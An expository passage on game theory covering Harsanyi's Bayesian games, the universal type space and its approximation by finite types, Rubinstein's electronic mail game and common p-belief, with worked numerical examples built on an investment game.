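# Approximating the universal type space with finite types: belief hierarchies and the Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris topology

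## Bayesian games, types and beliefs about beliefs, 1967–1968

In a game of incomplete information, at least one player does not know some fact that affects the payoffs. For example, a firm sets a price without knowing its rival's costs, or a bidder makes an offer without knowing what the other bidders would pay. Such a player needs beliefs about the missing fact and about the other players' beliefs, because they act on those beliefs while guessing at hers. Economists represent this chain of beliefs about beliefs with a type space, and in practice they use small ones. The space that contains every possible chain is far too large to compute with. Whether a small type space can replace it depends on how one defines closeness between chains of beliefs, and game theorists have proposed several definitions since the 1980s.

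The device comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics with John Nash and Reinhard Selten. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* credits him with the analysis of games with incomplete information. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, defined these as games in which some players lack full information about the rules: the payoffs, the strategies open to each player, or how much the others know. He distinguished this from imperfect information, which concerns moves already made in a game whose rules everyone knows. A poker player who cannot see her opponent's cards, for example, has imperfect information. Game theorists had studied imperfect information at length but had done little work on incomplete information.

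Players can be ignorant of the rules of a game in many ways, but Harsanyi reduced them all to ignorance of payoffs. If player 1 does not know whether player 2 can use some strategy, one can instead assume that player 2 has the strategy but may get such a low payoff from it that she would never use it. Player 1 is then uncertain about a payoff. A single unknown, the payoff state θ, can therefore represent every kind of ignorance about the rules, and it is assumed here to come from a finite set Θ.

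### An investment game

The running example is a small game that *Topologies on types* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris, 2006) also uses. Two players simultaneously choose Invest or Not, and the payoff state is either 1 (good) or 0 (bad). The table gives a player's own payoff.

| | θ = 1, other invests | θ = 1, other does not | θ = 0, whatever the other does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest | 1 | −2 | −2 |
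| Not | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the probability a player assigns to the event that the state is good and the other player invests. The expected payoff from investing is then p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2, which is at least zero exactly when p is at least 2/3.

A player can therefore be sure that the state is good and still stay out if she doubts that the other will come in. The other player faces the same threshold, so his choice depends on his beliefs about the state and about what she will do, which in turn depends on her beliefs.

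Harsanyi blamed this regress for the theory's slow progress. In his version, each player knows her own payoff function but not her opponent's. Player 1's first-order expectation is a probability distribution over player 2's possible payoff functions. Her second-order expectation is a distribution over the first-order expectations that player 2 might hold, her third-order expectation is a distribution over his possible second-order ones, and so on without end. With n players, each must form n − 1 first-order expectations and (n − 1)² second-order ones. Probability distributions over spaces of functions also raise technical difficulties. Robert Aumann had shown how to overcome these, but Harsanyi still thought that any model that wrote out the whole sequence would be "extremely complicated and cumbersome".

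### Harsanyi's types

Harsanyi avoided writing out the sequence of beliefs about beliefs by collecting everything a player privately knows, about both her own payoffs and her own beliefs, in one variable. Each possible value of this variable is a type of that player. She knows her own type but generally not anyone else's.

Harsanyi then replaced the original game with one in which chance first draws a type for every player from a joint probability distribution that all of them know. Each player sees only her own type and then chooses an action. Because the players know the distribution, they know the rules of the game and are uncertain only about the outcome of a chance move. This turns a game of incomplete information into a game of complete but imperfect information, which the standard methods can handle.

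He illustrated the step with two firms that compete on price. Neither knows the other's costs or finances, or how much the other has found out. He replaced this uncertainty with four chance events. Two determine the firms' costs and finances, one for each firm, and the other two determine how much each firm learns about its rival. Each firm observes its own two events, and both know the joint distribution of all four.

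For the replacement to be valid, the probabilities a player calculates in the new game after learning her type must equal the subjective probabilities she held in the original game. Harsanyi then postulated that a player who maximises expected payoff will choose by the same rule in both games, since she uses a subjective probability of 0.9 exactly as she would use a known objective chance of 0.9.

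The draw does not have to be a real event. Harsanyi called it unrealistic to suppose that a player exists for a while before she has a type. Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, treats the draw as a metaphor, with players behaving as if they had started out equally ignorant and then learned their types. Selten proposed a version in which no player exists before having a type. Every type is a separate player who picks a strategy, and a lottery then selects one of them to fill each role. His version also works when the beliefs of the different types cannot all be derived from one joint distribution.

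### The formal objects

For two players, i and j, a finite type space consists of a finite set of types Tᵢ for each player and a map

πᵢ : Tᵢ → Δ(Tⱼ × Θ),

where Δ(X) stands for the set of probability distributions on X. The number πᵢ[tᵢ](tⱼ, θ) is the probability that type tᵢ gives to the event that the other player is of type tⱼ and the payoff state is θ. Dekel and colleagues use this definition and also allow countably many types. It mentions no second-order or third-order beliefs, because these follow from the maps.

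A type space has a common prior if one probability distribution μ on T₁ × T₂ × Θ yields every type's belief by conditioning: πᵢ[tᵢ](tⱼ, θ) equals μ(tᵢ, tⱼ, θ) divided by the total probability that μ gives to tᵢ. A type space need not have one. For example, if each player has a single type, and player 1's type gives θ = 1 probability 0.9 while player 2's gives it 0.5, the type space is valid but no single distribution produces both beliefs. Harsanyi worked mostly with the case where a common prior exists, which he called the consistent case. In the last instalment, *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III*, he showed that the prior is then essentially unique, meaning that if two priors both fit, the analysis gives the same results with either.

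A one-shot Bayesian game adds actions and payoffs to a type space: a finite set of actions Aᵢ for each player, and a payoff gᵢ(aᵢ, aⱼ, θ) that depends on both actions and on the state. The players choose once, simultaneously, each knowing only her own type. A strategy σᵢ assigns an action to every type in Tᵢ. Two strategies form a Bayesian equilibrium if, for each player i and every type tᵢ, the action σᵢ(tᵢ) maximises

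Σ πᵢ[tᵢ](tⱼ, θ) · gᵢ(a, σⱼ(tⱼ), θ)

over all actions a in Aᵢ, where the sum runs over all pairs (tⱼ, θ). In words, every type does as well as she can, given her own belief and the other player's strategy.

Bayesian equilibrium is another form of Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one per player, from which nobody gains by deviating alone. If the players choose whole strategies before they learn their types, a player's expected payoff is a sum with one term for each of her types, weighted by the probability of that type, and she can maximise each term separately. Battigalli notes that as long as each player gives every one of her own types positive probability, the Bayesian equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the game played at this earlier stage.

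The equivalence also implies that every finite Bayesian game has a Bayesian equilibrium, because every finite game has a Nash equilibrium once players may randomise. Hellman and Levy, in *Bayesian Games with a Continuum of States*, stress that Harsanyi's theorem covers only games in which everything is finite. They cite a three-player game by Robert Simon, with a continuum of states, that has no equilibrium in measurable strategies (roughly, strategies regular enough for expected payoffs to make sense). The existence of equilibrium is therefore another reason, besides computation, to prefer a finite type space.

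### A type space with two signals

The state θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Two players each privately receive a signal that is right with probability 0.9, and the signals are independent given θ. A player's type is "high" if her signal indicates θ = 1 and "low" if it indicates θ = 0. With two types per player, the common prior has eight entries, one for each combination of θ and the players' types.

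| | θ = 1, player 2 high | θ = 1, player 2 low | θ = 0, player 2 high | θ = 0, player 2 low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 high | 0.405 | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.045 |
| Player 1 low | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.405 |

The top left entry, for instance, is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9. Each row adds up to 0.5, so dividing a row by 0.5 gives the belief of the corresponding type of player 1. The game is symmetric, so player 2's types have matching beliefs.

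| | θ = 1, other high | θ = 1, other low | θ = 0, other high | θ = 0, other low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief of a high type | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Belief of a low type | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

These two rows contain the entire chain of beliefs. Adding up the entries with θ = 1 gives the first-order beliefs. A high type assigns the good state probability 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.9, and a low type assigns it 0.1.

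Second-order beliefs come from the same table, with each label for the other player replaced by the first-order belief it carries. "Other high" becomes "the other gives the good state 0.9", and "other low" becomes "the other gives it 0.1". A high type gives probability 0.81 to the state being good and the other player giving it 0.9, and probability 0.09 to the state being good and the other giving it 0.1. The rest of the row converts in the same way. Summing over the states, she gives probability 0.82 to the other player being optimistic and 0.18 to his being pessimistic.

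A second-order belief covers the state and the other player's belief jointly. This matters because the decision to invest depends on the joint probability of 0.81, which the separate probabilities of 0.9 and 0.82 do not determine. If the two were independent, the joint probability would be about 0.74. It is higher because a good state makes a high signal for the other player more likely.

One more substitution gives the third-order beliefs. Each type of the other player also has a second-order belief. If he is high, he gives probability 0.82 to her being optimistic, and if he is low, he gives it 0.18. So if she is high, she gives probability 0.82 to "he gives 0.82 to my being optimistic" and 0.18 to "he gives 0.18 to my being optimistic". The full third-order belief again includes the state, with the same four numbers as before.

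Dekel and colleagues state the general rule. Once every type's beliefs up to order k are known, the probability that tᵢ assigns at order k + 1 to a state θ and a particular list of the other player's beliefs is the sum of πᵢ[tᵢ](tⱼ, θ) over all types tⱼ that hold those beliefs. The type's beliefs at all orders form its belief hierarchy. The hierarchy is coherent by construction, meaning that dropping the newest layer from a higher-order belief gives back the belief one order below. The two rows still determine the whole infinite sequence that Harsanyi wanted to avoid, so anyone who needs the seventh order can compute it from them.

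Suppose these players play the investment game and player 2 follows the strategy "invest if high, otherwise not". A high player 1 then assigns probability 0.81 to the event that the state is good and player 2 invests. Her expected payoff from investing is 0.81 − 2 × 0.19 = 0.43, more than the zero she gets from Not. A low player 1 assigns the same event probability 0.09, so her expected payoff from investing is 0.09 − 2 × 0.91 = −1.73. Each type does best by following the strategy, so it is a Bayesian equilibrium when both players use it. Never investing is also an equilibrium, because neither player wants to invest alone.

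The result depends on how accurate the signals are. If they were right only 80 per cent of the time, a high type would still believe the state is good with probability 0.8, which is above 2/3. But she would assign a probability of only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to the state being good and the other player also being a high type. Low types never invest, whatever they expect of others, so the probability that the state is good and the other player invests is at most 0.64, and she stays out. Investment becomes possible once the square of the signals' accuracy reaches 2/3, at an accuracy of about 0.816.

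### Which type space?

These calculations all took the type space as given. We now keep a high player 1's first-order belief at 0.9 and change the rest of the type space.

Suppose that both players see the same signal, which is correct with probability 0.9. After a high signal, each knows that the other saw it too, and each expects 0.9 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.7 if both invest. Now suppose that only player 1 receives a signal, and both players know this. Player 2 then gives the good state probability 0.5, which is below the 2/3 needed for investing, so he never invests. After a high signal, player 1 is still 90 per cent sure that the state is good, but she would lose 2 for certain by investing. Investing can therefore be rational for her when each player has a private signal or both see the same one, but not when she alone is informed, even though the actions, the payoffs and her belief about the state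 are the same in all three cases.

The description of a one-shot game does not determine which of these type spaces is right, because the players act only once and their beliefs come from earlier events that the description omits. In *Hierarchies of belief and interim rationalizability*, Ely and Pęski (2006) explain that analysts usually write down the states, actions and payoffs, then specify the players' belief hierarchies, and then find a suitable type space to model them. The last two steps are the analyst's choice. Battigalli adds that in economic models it is often unclear whether the types represent only private information or also differences of opinion that go beyond it.

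In his 1991 textbook, quoted in the blog post *bayesian games* (2010), Roger Myerson finds some reassurance in the generality of the framework. Building an accurate model may be extremely difficult, but nobody will ever prove that a given conflict cannot be described by any Bayesian game, however complicated. This is little reassurance to a researcher who has to choose a particular game. In principle, she could avoid the choice by working in the space of all belief hierarchies, which Mertens and Zamir (1985) constructed in *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information*. Applied researchers instead choose a few types, as in the example with two signals, and they need some reason to think that a richer description of the same players would not have overturned the answer.

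## The universal type space and its first approximation by finite types, 1985–1998

The beliefs in a type space refer only to the types in that space. As Heifetz and Samet (1998) point out in *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs*, a modeller who fixes one type space may therefore miss types that appear only in a larger one. Without a largest type space, "all possible types" has no definite meaning. Mertens and Zamir constructed such a space in 1985, starting from the payoff states alone and adding beliefs one order at a time.

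### Building the hierarchies

For two players and a finite set Θ of payoff states, the construction uses a sequence of sets:

X₀ = Θ
X₁ = X₀ × Δ(X₀)
Xₖ = Xₖ₋₁ × Δ(Xₖ₋₁) for every k ≥ 1.

An element of Xₖ consists of a payoff state and the other player's beliefs of orders 1 to k. A player's belief of order k + 1, written δₖ₊₁, is a probability distribution over Xₖ, and her belief hierarchy is the sequence (δ₁, δ₂, δ₃, …).

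With two payoff states, as in the investment game, a first-order belief is a single number between 0 and 1, the probability of the good state. The set X₁ then consists of two line segments, one for each state. The point 0.9 on the segment for θ = 1 means that the state is good and the other player gives the good state probability 0.9. A second-order belief is a probability distribution over the two segments. The high type with a private signal puts probability 0.81 on that point and the remaining 0.19 on three other points. But a second-order belief can also be spread smoothly along the segments or over infinitely many points, and no fixed number of parameters can describe all such beliefs. Third-order beliefs are distributions over a set that includes all of these distributions.

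Hierarchies computed from a type space are automatically coherent, but an arbitrary sequence of beliefs need not be. For example, δ₁ might give the good state probability 0.9 while δ₂ puts a total of only 0.6 on the segment for θ = 1. Coherence requires, for every k ≥ 2,

marg δₖ = δₖ₋₁,

where "marg" stands for the distribution over Xₖ₋₂ that is left after summing over the newest layer of beliefs. Mertens and Zamir also let each player hold beliefs about her own beliefs, so they need a further condition, that she is certain of what she herself believes. The two-player version above avoids this by including only the other player's beliefs.

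### From a sequence to a single belief

To compute an expected payoff, a player needs a single probability distribution over everything that matters to her, but a hierarchy is an infinite sequence of distributions. The central result of the 1985 paper is that a coherent hierarchy is equivalent to a single distribution.

Brandenburger and Dekel gave a more elementary proof in *Hierarchies of beliefs and common knowledge* (1993). Oyama's lecture slides on the article, also titled *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Common Knowledge* (2015), lay out the steps. Let T⁰ be the set of all sequences of beliefs and T¹ the set of coherent ones. By Kolmogorov's extension theorem, each coherent sequence has exactly one distribution over Θ × T⁰ that agrees with it at every order. So a coherent hierarchy determines a belief about the state and the other player's entire hierarchy.

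That belief might still give positive probability to the other player being incoherent. Let T² therefore contain the hierarchies in T¹ that are certain the other player's hierarchy is in T¹. Let T³ contain those that are certain it is in T², and so on. The hierarchies that survive every round form the universal type space T*, and they satisfy

T* ≅ Δ(Θ × T*).

The symbol ≅ stands for a one-to-one correspondence that is continuous in both directions. It matches the hierarchies in T* with all possible beliefs about the payoff state and the other player's hierarchy. The formula describes types through beliefs about types, but it isn't circular because the construction behind it starts only from Θ. Harsanyi's map πᵢ assigns each label a belief about the state and the other player's type. The correspondence does the same for each hierarchy in T*, so T* is itself a type space, and Harsanyi's shortcut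 of working with types loses no coherent hierarchy.

The step from a sequence to a single distribution relies on topological assumptions about the set of payoff states. Mertens and Zamir assumed that the set is compact, and Brandenburger and Dekel assumed that it is a complete separable metric space. A finite Θ satisfies both. Heifetz and Samet showed that the step can fail without such assumptions. In a companion paper, they constructed a set of states and a coherent hierarchy on it that does not extend to a probability distribution over the coherent hierarchies. They also showed that a universal type space still exists, by collecting every description of beliefs that occurs in at least one type space instead of starting from a coherence condition. Dekel and colleagues note that for finite Θ this gives the same universal space as the construction above.

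### Ordinary type spaces inside the universal one

One places an ordinary type space inside T* by replacing each label with the belief hierarchy it generates. The type space with two private signals becomes two points, the hierarchy h of a high type and the hierarchy l of a low type. Both players have the same two hierarchies because the example is symmetric. A player with hierarchy h assigns probability 0.82 to the other player having h and 0.18 to the other player having l. These probabilities are reversed for a player with hierarchy l.

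A set of hierarchies is a belief-closed subspace if every hierarchy in it assigns probability 1 to the other player's hierarchy also being in the set. The pair {h, l} is belief-closed, but {h} alone is not, because h assigns probability 0.18 to l.

The other two versions of the investment example, one with a shared signal and one with only one informed player, are also belief-closed subspaces of T*. The high type of player 1 has the same first-order belief in all three versions but a different second-order belief in each, so it corresponds to a different point of T* in each version. A modeller who works in T* does not have to choose among the three type spaces in advance but must still decide which hierarchies the players might have.

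Replacing labels with hierarchies can merge types. Suppose the two players with private signals also watch a coin toss that has nothing to do with the payoffs. Each player now has four types, such as "high, heads" and "high, tails". These two types have the same beliefs about the state, about the other player's beliefs about the state, and so on at every order, so both map to h. Different types in the same type space that have the same belief hierarchy are called redundant. Mertens and Zamir showed that a type space without redundant types maps one-to-one into T*.

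Redundant types can nevertheless behave differently in equilibrium. In one equilibrium of the investment game, high types invest after heads and everybody stays out after tails. A high type who sees heads gives probability 0.81 to the state being good and the other player investing, as she did before the coin was added. "High, heads" therefore invests and "high, tails" does not, although their hierarchies are identical. Dekel and colleagues add that two types with the same hierarchy can even have different equilibrium strategies available to them. Anyone who studies behaviour on T* therefore has to use a theory of behaviour that ignores such differences or keep track of more than belief hierarchies.

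A finite type is a hierarchy that belongs to a finite belief-closed subspace. To test whether a hierarchy is a finite type, Dekel and colleagues list the hierarchies of the other player that it directly reaches, meaning those in the support of its belief. (If the belief is concentrated on finitely many hierarchies, these are the ones with positive probability.) They then add the hierarchies that those reach, and so on. The type is finite exactly when the complete list is finite. From h, the first step gives h and l, and later steps add nothing, so h is a finite type. If each player instead saw a reading on a continuous scale with normally distributed noise, every type would reach a continuum of hierarchies at the first step.

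The test has to use hierarchies because counting labels can mislead. Dekel and colleagues give the example of a game with one possible payoff state in which the players also watch a public random draw. If the draw has infinitely many possible outcomes, each player has infinitely many types, but they all have the same hierarchy, which is a finite type.

### Why modellers want finite types

T* is impractical to work with because it contains every possible type. Mertens and Zamir remark that even when the set of payoff states is finite, the universal space and most of its belief-closed subspaces have high cardinality, while most work on incomplete information assumes finitely many states of the world. A finite type space can be written as a table, and a computer can check every type's best reply. Large type spaces can also be convenient, since calculus is sometimes easier than a long table.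 Hellman (2012), in *A Game with No Bayesian Approximate Equilibria*, quotes a textbook passage in which Myerson says that examples with infinite type sets are often easier to analyse than examples with large finite ones.

Games with infinite type spaces may also have no equilibrium in measurable strategies, a problem that does not arise with finite ones. Simon and Tomkowicz (2017), in *A Bayesian Game without epsilon equilibria*, explain how this happens in Robert Simon's three-player game of 2003. The game's state space splits into uncountably many countable pieces, each of probability zero, and the players always have common knowledge of which piece they are in. Each piece has an equilibrium, but these equilibria cannot be combined into a measurable equilibrium of the whole game.

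Hellman (2014), in *A game with no Bayesian approximate equilibria*, showed that even an approximate equilibrium, in which no type can gain more than some small ε by deviating, can fail to exist. The version in his 2012 preprint has two players with two actions each. A state consists of a positive whole number and an infinite sequence of plus and minus signs. When the number is 1, one of the players knows the state exactly. Every other type considers three states possible, with probability 1/3 each. Each type's best action depends on what one particular type of the other player does. Roughly, the type wants to copy that action if the relevant sign is plus and do the opposite if it is minus. The other player's type depends in the same way on another type of the first player, and the chain never ends. For any ε below 1/100, whatever measurable strategies the players use, some type could gain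 more than ε by switching.

Simon and Tomkowicz point out that, for every ε > 0, Hellman's game has measurable strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating, on average over all her types. When ε is small, the types who make large mistakes therefore have very low total probability. But they also constructed a three-player game in which even this weaker kind of approximate equilibrium does not exist for any ε up to 1/1000.

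Such failures occur only in special type spaces. According to *Bayesian games with nested information* (2024), Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber proved in 1985 that equilibria exist in a broad class of games with infinitely many types. Roughly, their condition is that the joint distribution of the types has a density relative to the distribution they would have if they were independent. Hellman and Levy later found an exact condition for type spaces in which every type considers at most countably many states possible. Every game on such a type space has a measurable equilibrium if a countable list of events generates all the events that can be common knowledge. If no such list exists, some game on a type space with the same common-knowledge events has no measurable equilibrium.

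A finite model has an equilibrium even if the original game has no measurable equilibrium, so the model may not be a faithful copy. Judging how well it approximates the original requires a definition of closeness between belief hierarchies.

### Topologies, metrics and dense sets

A metric gives a distance between any two points of a space. The distance is zero only between a point and itself, it is the same in both directions, and a detour through a third point never makes it shorter. A topology determines which sequences converge to which points but assigns no distances, and many metrics can produce the same topology. When a topology comes from a metric, its convergent sequences describe it completely, so one can define a topology of this kind on types by saying when types converge.

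A set is dense in a space if every point of the space is a limit of points in the set. For example, the fractions are dense in the real numbers. The square root of 2 is not a fraction, but the fractions 1.4, 1.41, 1.414 and so on converge to it.

Whether a set is dense depends on the topology. The stricter a topology's condition for convergence, the harder it is for a set to be dense. The discrete topology is the strictest: a sequence converges to a point only if it eventually equals that point, so finite types would approximate only themselves. A claim that finite types are dense is therefore more informative when the topology is stricter.

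The product topology is the most common topology for belief hierarchies. It builds on weak convergence. Probability distributions μₙ converge weakly to a distribution μ if, for every bounded continuous function f, the average of f under μₙ approaches its average under μ. Suppose that, under μₙ, a player is certain that the other player gives the good state probability 0.9 + 1/n, for n from 10 upwards. These distributions converge weakly to certainty that the other player gives it exactly 0.9, because 0.9 + 1/n approaches 0.9. They do so even though every μₙ gives the event "exactly 0.9" probability 0 and the limit gives it probability 1.

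In the product topology, a sequence of types tⁿ converges to a type t if, for each k, the kth-order belief of tⁿ converges weakly to the kth-order belief of t. Different orders may converge at very different speeds. For example, if tⁿ agrees with t on the first n orders, the sequence converges to t even if tⁿ differs greatly from t at every higher order, because the kth-order beliefs are identical whenever n ≥ k.

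Dekel and colleagues write down a metric that produces this topology:

d(t, t′) = Σₖ βᵏ dₖ(t, t′), with 0 < β < 1.

Here dₖ is the Prokhorov distance between the two kth-order beliefs, which is the smallest number γ such that, for every event, the probability one belief assigns to the event is at most γ more than the probability the other assigns to landing within γ of it. For example, certainty that the other player's first-order belief is 0.90 is a distance of 0.01 from certainty that it is 0.91. The Prokhorov distance is never more than 1, so if β is 1/2 and two types agree on their first nine orders, all later orders together add at most 1/2⁹, or about 0.002, to the distance between the types.

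### The approximation theorem of 1985

Mertens and Zamir proved that finite types are dense in the universal type space under the product topology. Their theorem is about whole models. For any closed belief-closed subspace and any standard of closeness in the product topology, however strict, there is a finite belief-closed subspace such that every type in either subspace is close to some type in the other. The finite model therefore adds no hierarchies unlike those in the original. They presented the result as "some justification" for the habit of assuming finitely many states of the world.

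The proof simplifies the model by grouping similar types. Because T* is compact, finitely many small cells cover it, and one can divide each player's types into these cells so that any two types in a cell are close. From each cell c, pick one representative type, t_c. The finite type space has one type for each cell, with the belief

πᵢ[c](c′, θ) = the probability that t_c gives to the state being θ and the other player's type being in cell c′.

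The new type for cell c has the same belief as the representative t_c, except that it does not distinguish between the other player's types within a cell. For example, t_c might give probability 0.3 to the state being good and the other player's type being in a cell whose types have first-order beliefs between 0.70 and 0.71. The new type gives the whole 0.3 to the state being good and the other player having a single type, with a first-order belief of, say, 0.704.

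The change affects what the players believe about each other, so Mertens and Zamir also had to check that the new types have nearly the right hierarchies. They did this one order at a time. Grouping the other player's types does not change what t_c believes about the state, so the new type's first-order belief is exactly that of t_c and is close to that of every other type in the cell. At the second order, the new type's belief differs from that of t_c only because some probability has moved from the other player's true first-order beliefs to nearby ones. Under weak convergence, moving probability a short distance is a small change, so the second-order beliefs are close too. In general, if the cells are small enough and all new types are nearly right up to order k, their beliefs at order k + 1 are also nearly right.

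Each further order of beliefs may require smaller cells. But any given standard of closeness in the product topology restricts only finitely many orders, so the cell size that works for the last of them gives the finite model.

The theorem's standard of approximation is therefore fairly easy to meet, since a finite model can meet it and still be wrong about every order beyond the last one the standard restricts. The product topology is also permissive about common priors. Many hierarchies in T* are incompatible with any common prior. For instance, Mertens and Zamir show that beliefs chosen freely for two types of each player generally cannot all be derived from a single distribution. Yet Dekel and colleagues report a 2003 proof by Barton Lipman that finite types with a common prior are also dense in the product topology, so even a hierarchy that contradicts every common prior is the limit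 of finite types that have one.

Mertens and Zamir's approximation concerns beliefs, but a modeller usually wants to approximate what players do. A good approximation of a player's beliefs can be a poor approximation of the player's behaviour, because the best action sometimes depends on very high orders of belief, which have almost no weight in the product topology. Ariel Rubinstein showed this in 1989 with his electronic mail game.

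## The electronic mail game and approximate common knowledge, 1989

Rubinstein's game is closely related to the coordinated attack problem, a puzzle from computer science about unreliable communication. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, describe two generals camped on separate hilltops above an enemy. Only the first general knows whether the enemy is unprepared, and an attack succeeds only if the enemy is unprepared and both divisions attack. The generals communicate through messengers, who sometimes get lost. Suppose neither general may ever risk attacking alone or attacking a prepared enemy. The first general then needs confirmation that his message arrived, the second needs confirmation that the first confirmation arrived, and so on, so the generals never attack, however many messages get through.

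Most commanders would accept a small risk. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that the problem can persist even when the messengers are very reliable and the players accept risks to maximise their own expected payoffs.

### The messages and the types

Only player 1 learns the payoff state. If the state is good, her computer automatically sends a message to player 2's computer, which automatically confirms it. Her computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small probability α of getting lost, and the first loss ends the exchange. Each player sees how many messages her own computer has sent and then chooses an action.

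Dekel and colleagues use a variant with the payoffs of the investment game, in which investing pays only if the state is good and the other player invests with probability at least 2/3. They set the probability of the bad state equal to α, which keeps the formulas short. They also add a separate case, with probability δ, in which the good state is common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

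Let t₁ₖ be the type of player 1 whose computer has sent k − 1 messages, and t₂ₖ the corresponding type of player 2. The types in the separate case are t₁∞ and t₂∞. The common prior is as follows.

| Types | θ | What happened | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| t₁₁ and t₂₁ | 0 | No message | (1 − δ)α |
| t₁₂ and t₂₁ | 1 | First message lost | (1 − δ)α(1 − α) |
| t₁₂ and t₂₂ | 1 | Second message lost | (1 − δ)α(1 − α)² |
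| t₁₃ and t₂₂ | 1 | Third message lost | (1 − δ)α(1 − α)³ |
| … | 1 | … | … |
| t₁∞ and t₂∞ | 1 | Common knowledge | δ |

Consider type t₁₂, whose computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either her message got lost, which had probability α, or it arrived and the reply got lost, which had probability (1 − α)α. By Bayes' rule, the probability that her own message got lost is

α / (α + (1 − α)α) = 1/(2 − α).

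This is always slightly more than 1/2, because the reply can get lost only if the first message arrived. If α is 0.01, it is about 0.5025.

The same calculation works for every later type. The types can be listed in the order t₁₁, t₂₁, t₁₂, t₂₂, t₁₃, t₂₃ and so on. A player of any type after the first assigns probability 1/(2 − α) to the other player having the type just before his in this list and (1 − α)/(2 − α) to the other player having the type just after it. A player of type t₁₁ knows that the state is bad and that the other player has type t₂₁.

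### Why nobody invests

Type t₁₁ will not invest, since she knows that the state is bad and would lose 2. Type t₂₁ gives that case probability 1/(2 − α). Even if he is sure that player 1 invests whenever the state is good, his expected payoff from investing is

(1 − α)/(2 − α) × 1 + 1/(2 − α) × (−2) = −(1 + α)/(2 − α),

which is below −1/2. He therefore stays out too.

Type t₁₂ knows that the state is good. But she gives probability 1/(2 − α) to the other player being t₂₁, who stays out, so her expected payoff from investing is at most the same negative number. Type t₂₂ then stays out for the same reason, because he gives probability 1/(2 − α) to the other player being t₁₂. Repeating the argument eliminates Invest for t₁ₖ and t₂ₖ at every finite k. The argument assumes only that the players avoid actions that cannot be best replies, that they expect the same of each other, and so on, and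 does not require them to be in equilibrium.

If α is 0.01 and player 1's computer starts sending, an average of 99 messages arrive before one is lost. Greater reliability would not lead the players to invest, because the probability 1/(2 − α) stays above 1/2 however small α is. Allowing them to make small mistakes would not either, because every type would lose more than 1/2 by investing.

At the limit types, by contrast, neither action can be eliminated. Type t₁∞ is certain that the state is good and that the other player is t₂∞, and t₂∞ is likewise certain that the state is good and that the other player is t₁∞. Both invest and earn 1 if each expects the other to invest, and both stay out if each expects the other to stay out.

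### Beliefs that converge and behaviour that does not

Type t₁₂ knows that the state is good but does not know whether player 2 knows it. Type t₁₃ knows that the state is good, that player 2 knows this, and that player 2 knows that she knows it. She does not know whether player 2 knows that she knows that he knows. Each additional confirmation she receives adds two orders of knowledge. Dekel and colleagues find that the beliefs of t₁ₖ agree with those of t₁∞ at the first 2k − 3 orders.

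The number of orders at which the beliefs of t₁ₖ and t₁∞ match grows without limit as k increases, so t₁ₖ converges to t₁∞ in the product topology. Yet t₁ₖ never invests, although t₁∞ may.

Elimination reaches t₁ₖ in round 2k − 2, and her beliefs first differ from those of t₁∞ at order 2k − 2, which is the 98th order when k is 50. The order of the beliefs that decide her behaviour therefore rises with k, so convergence at each fixed order does not ensure that her behaviour converges. Many orders of knowledge are thus not a close substitute for common knowledge.

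The limit type t₁∞ is a finite type, since it belongs to the belief-closed pair of t₁∞ and t₂∞. The types t₁ₖ are not finite, because each gives some probability to a type later in the list, which does the same. But one can make them finite by cutting off the table of probabilities after the row for t₁ₙ and t₂ₙ, for some large n, and rescaling the remaining entries. Type t₂ₙ is then certain that the other player is of type t₁ₙ, and the elimination works as before. Capping the number of messages the computers can send is a different change, and it can make investment possible again. The cut-off table is a finite model in which nobody invests, yet as n grows it contains types as close as one likes to t₁∞ in the product topology.

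### A good plan that one type would abandon

The failure occurs even though some plans would benefit both players. Leave aside the case of common knowledge and let α be 0.01. Suppose player 1 invests whenever the state is good and player 2 invests whenever he has received a message. Both invest with probability 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, and player 1 invests alone with probability 0.0099. Before either player learns their type, player 1's expected payoff from this plan is 0.9801 − 2 × 0.0099 = 0.9603 and player 2's is 0.9801, whereas each would get zero by staying out.

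The only type who would depart from the plan is t₁₂, who expects to lose about 0.51 by following it. This type has probability just under 0.02, so player 1 can raise her expected payoff by only about 0.01 by changing what it does. As in Hellman's game, the two definitions of approximate equilibrium give different results. The plan is an approximate equilibrium for ε = 0.01 if one averages each player's gains over her types, but ε must be at least about 0.5 if the limit applies to every type separately. Monderer and Samet (1996), in *Proximity of Information in Games with Incomplete Information*, call the first kind ex-ante and the second ex-post.

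If t₁₂ stays out, t₂₂ no longer wants to invest, and then neither does t₁₃, so one unlikely type is enough to undo the whole plan. Monderer and Samet describe this as a small local difference in information that spreads because the players' information overlaps. Morris and Shin find that the generals in the story fail to attack only because they decide after the messages have gone out and each would rather have the other attack alone than do so himself. If the generals could commit in advance, or if they had the same payoffs, they could attack together with high probability.

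### Common p-belief

In the same year as Rubinstein's article, Monderer and Samet's *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (1989) developed a measure of how close players are to common knowledge. The measure replaces knowledge with belief with probability at least p. An event is common p-belief if everyone assigns it probability at least p, everyone assigns probability at least p to everyone doing so, and so on.

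Kajii and Morris (1997), in *Common p-Belief*, give an equivalent definition, also due to Monderer and Samet, that avoids having to check infinitely many conditions. An event F is p-evident if, whenever it occurs, everyone gives it probability at least p. An event E is common p-belief exactly when some p-evident event F has occurred and everyone gives E probability at least p whenever F occurs. It is therefore enough to find one such F. The equivalence generalises Robert Aumann's earlier characterisation of common knowledge.

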